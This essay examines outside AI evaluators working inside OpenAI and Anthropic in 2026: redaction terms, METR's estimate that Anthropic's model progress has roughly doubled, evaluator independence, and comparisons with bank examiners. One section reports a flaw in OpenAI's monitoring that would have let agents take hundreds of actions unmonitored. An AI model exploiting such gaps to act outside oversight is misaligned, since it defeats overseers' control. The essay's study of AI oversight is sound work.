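| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR's study of AI progress at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced 15 October | Four months, announced 16 November |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | A few narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence |
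| What evaluators can say about redactions | They can't disclose them | Whether there are any, and whether findings depend on them | What kind of information is missing, and whether they agree | How they affect the conclusions |

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI in July. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops they used stayed there. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

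OpenAI presumably wanted the monitoring system it had built to work, so it had little reason to leave such a hole on purpose. The two newcomers found it within three weeks. They may have been especially good at looking for such things, or they may have benefited from not sharing the assumptions of the system's builders. An outsider without access to the code could hardly have found it.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes when they published. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. They couldn't disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers can't tell whether the summary is short because there was little more to say or because OpenAI removed the rest. METR has had better terms in its later work.

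### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In the larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR asked whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D), and by how much. If each model helps build the next one faster, people will have less time to check each model before it starts work on its successor.

Anthropic had already committed to a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development. In August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

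METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the question. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, the computing power it uses, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI systems had done by themselves. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

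METR's best measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the one for the index alone, although METR had much more evidence. Much of the additional evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves.

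The index could also mislead. It relies on tasks whose results are easy to check, so Anthropic may be making slower progress on other work. The earlier rate may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look impressive. But METR says that the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly through AI that assists researchers rather than replacing them. It thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

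### Did METR go native?

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

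Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the employee polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. An evaluator who heard the employees' claims every day might instead come to believe them.

Suppose improving a model takes 100 days, of which staff spend 50 working and 50 waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the experiments, the same improvement takes about 54 days. Progress is then only about 1.8 times as fast, even if every employee answered the poll accurately.

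METR also depended on the two Anthropic employees it worked with most closely, who it believes know more than anyone else there about measuring this kind of speed-up. They met METR often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. Without them, METR would probably have misread much of what it saw. But if they had a blind spot, METR could easily have acquired it, much as a nuclear inspector may pick up the plant engineers' mistaken belief that a white deposit is harmless. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it got more detail, which suggests that it relied heavily on explanations from Anthropic's staff.

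METR had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, but most of its staff on the project now believe that one has occurred. This could mean that the evidence was good or that Anthropic's staff were persuasive. METR's earlier views were mixed, though, since it had also argued in a published note that AI plausibly more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do. Its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence that it had stayed independent of Anthropic.

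### What outsiders already knew

People without access had been trying to answer the same question. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a claim about how much one model helped Anthropic's staff, and suggested that better data from employees could settle the disagreement. Outsiders couldn't collect that data without Anthropic's help.

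Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at public signs such as revenue. Leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But Todd pointed out that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total. That can raise the combined growth rate even if no company's own rate rises. For example, if one company earns 10 and grows tenfold a year, while another earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

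The available estimates of Anthropic's speed-up don't all measure quite the same thing, but they give an idea of what access added.

| Estimate | What it could draw on | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, expectation for 2026 | Mostly public information | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Anthropic, technical report on Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's own data | At least 1.5 times |
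| Anthropic, technical report on Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's own data | About 1.7 times |
| METR, index only | The same index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | Everything Anthropic showed it | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

METR's figure is far above Greenblatt's, but Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7 already accounted for most of the difference. Infobae explains that METR's index estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. The two estimates are compatible, since METR's confidence interval includes 1.7. The unreleased models matter more to the argument than the small change in the number suggests, because they make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with the model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models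 could still argue this.

Access therefore changed the headline number only a little. It helped more in explaining the pace of improvement, because outsiders can measure how quickly released models improve but can't easily tell whether computing power, hiring or AI is responsible. Access also meant that someone other than Anthropic had checked a claim Anthropic had reasons to make.

### The public and private versions of a risk report

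METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with several levels of access, which lets readers compare what an overseer can say at each level.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated R&D and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, for example, that an employee survey was small and its wording could have affected the answers. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before taking it over completely. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen some non-public evidence through other work. A careful outside reader could have made many of these objections without it, but couldn't have replaced the poor estimate with a better one.

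METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, draws on a private version of that report and on other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it.

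Anthropic need not have misled anyone, since it may have removed the strongest evidence from the public version to protect its secrets, or read the same uncertain evidence more cautiously than METR did. Either way, a distant overseer who had only the public report would have underestimated the speed-up and could not have found the error from the report alone.

Rodriguez's description suggests that Anthropic's threshold is AI alone causing two years of progress in one. A doubled rate of progress falls slightly short of that if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, because AI by itself has then raised the rate to only about 1.8 times the old one. METR's uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so it was reasonable for METR to call it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but speaks of the study as her colleagues' work, went further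 and said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed it.

### When readers can't see the evidence

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

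Much of what METR saw was hard information, such as training records and test scores. Anthropic could have hidden a record from METR, but it would have had trouble forging a whole set of consistent records. The public has only METR's account of those records, so for the public the same information is soft. METR's close access improved its estimate but didn't make that estimate much easier for anyone else to check.

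This weakens some of METR's claims more than others. Anyone can compare the 1.9 with the scores of released models, and future releases will provide a further check. The claim that AI causes 80% of the speed-up depends mostly on redacted reasoning. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR found no clear sign that anything would do so in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about this.

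Redactions can also distort the evidence that remains. Suppose seven of METR's findings suggest that AI is the main cause of the speed-up and three suggest that it isn't. If Anthropic removes six of the seven because they would help its competitors, readers see one finding in favour and three against, and METR's conclusion looks careless. If Anthropic instead removes the three, the conclusion looks certain. METR can disclose that its conclusion depends on missing evidence, but readers still can't weigh that evidence. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the public one.

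Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He said Anthropic had probably got this trade-off right and was still reviewing it. He also wrote that METR had complete independence, that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

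This is a good argument against publishing the evidence, since competitors would read it, but a weaker one for letting only one outside organisation see it. A second evaluator, or an official with a duty of secrecy, could examine the same records without publishing anything that helps a competitor. In Gujarat, colleges repeated a fifth of the pollution auditors' measurements, and a similar check here might cover only the findings that METR's conclusions most depend on. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

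Anthropic would also want to keep this material from competitors even if it were safe to publish, so readers can infer little from the redactions about how dangerous the missing information is.

A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that would have let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. However, the three worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the evaluators who spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data. Greater access lets an evaluator find out more but also gives the company more reason to redact.

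### What evaluators might hope to gain

Before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. According to CNA, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR publicly asked AI companies to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's new terms for METR meet more of these requests than OpenAI's terms for Apollo.

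The companies still choose their evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. METR takes no fees, which removes the most obvious way to reward it. But it needs access for this kind of work, so a company could reward it with more access or punish it by inviting another evaluator next time.

SecureBio is in a more awkward position because Anthropic has said it will consider giving the organization more access and better publication rights after the current review. A reviewer who knows this has a reason to be agreeable, even if Anthropic intends to judge only the quality of her work. Anthropic could avoid the problem by deciding in advance what SecureBio will get next, whatever the review concludes.

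Other evaluators may have more to gain than access. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on evaluations and adversarial testing. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, so a harsh report by Faculty could cost Accenture money. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Few bank examiners are ever offered a reward that large, though Goodfire reportedly refused, which suggests that it values its independence.

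Refusing payment doesn't remove social ties, and METR has disclosed such ties between its staff and people at AI companies. These ties could weaken an evaluator's oversight, as they seem to weaken a company director's, but nobody has measured this among AI evaluators. The field is small, so a strict rule against social ties would leave few eligible evaluators, just as it would leave few eligible directors for company boards.

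METR's published record so far is moderately reassuring. It reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and said publicly that Anthropic's risk report understated the speed-up in the company's progress. Neither case is a perfect test of METR's candour. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards by the time the public heard about them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported that the company's progress had doubled, and that news may have worried regulators but pleased investors.

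The studies also lasted only three or eleven weeks, which is probably too little time for much familiarity to develop from the study alone. The Argentine loan officers' leniency grew over two years, so these results are weak evidence of how the same evaluators will behave after three years. METR's relationship with the companies is older than the studies, though, since it has tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI for years.

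### How much like bank examiners are they?

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to placing permanent examiners in the largest banks. The evaluators and bank examiners may well do similar daily work, since both have a desk in the building, read internal documents and ask employees to explain them. Their legal and institutional positions are much less alike.

| | Resident examiner at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic |
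|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer | A public agency | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The agency, sometimes out of fees from banks | METR, out of donations |
| Who can end the access | The agency | Anthropic |
| Who can read the full findings | The agency | METR and Anthropic |
| Who can order changes | The agency | Anthropic |

METR is financially independent of the company it oversees, perhaps more so than an agency funded by fees from the banks it supervises. But Anthropic promised access voluntarily and could withdraw it. Anthropic probably won't expel METR, because doing so after such a public promise would be embarrassing. It could much more easily answer questions more slowly or invite METR to fewer meetings, and outsiders might not notice.

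Bank examiners' findings about particular banks are mostly confidential, so the public sees even less of them than it has seen of METR's work. But the banking agency reads the findings in full and can order the bank to act. When Anthropic redacts METR's report, there is no equivalent body that must receive the complete version. A government could appoint such a body without forcing Anthropic to publish its secrets.

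Six people is also a very small team compared with the OCC's teams at the largest banks, which averaged about 36 examiners in 2018. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks also get rotating staff. Six people may be enough to answer a narrow question, such as how fast Anthropic's models are improving. But they couldn't check everything the company does, so a clean report would be little evidence about the parts they hadn't examined.

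METR will be working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may recognise at one company a problem it has seen at the other, an advantage over an examiner who spends years in a single bank. Working at both also makes the companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. If the companies require each evaluator to work for only one of them, they'll protect their secrets, but evaluators will no longer be able to compare companies and will depend even more on the one that lets them in.
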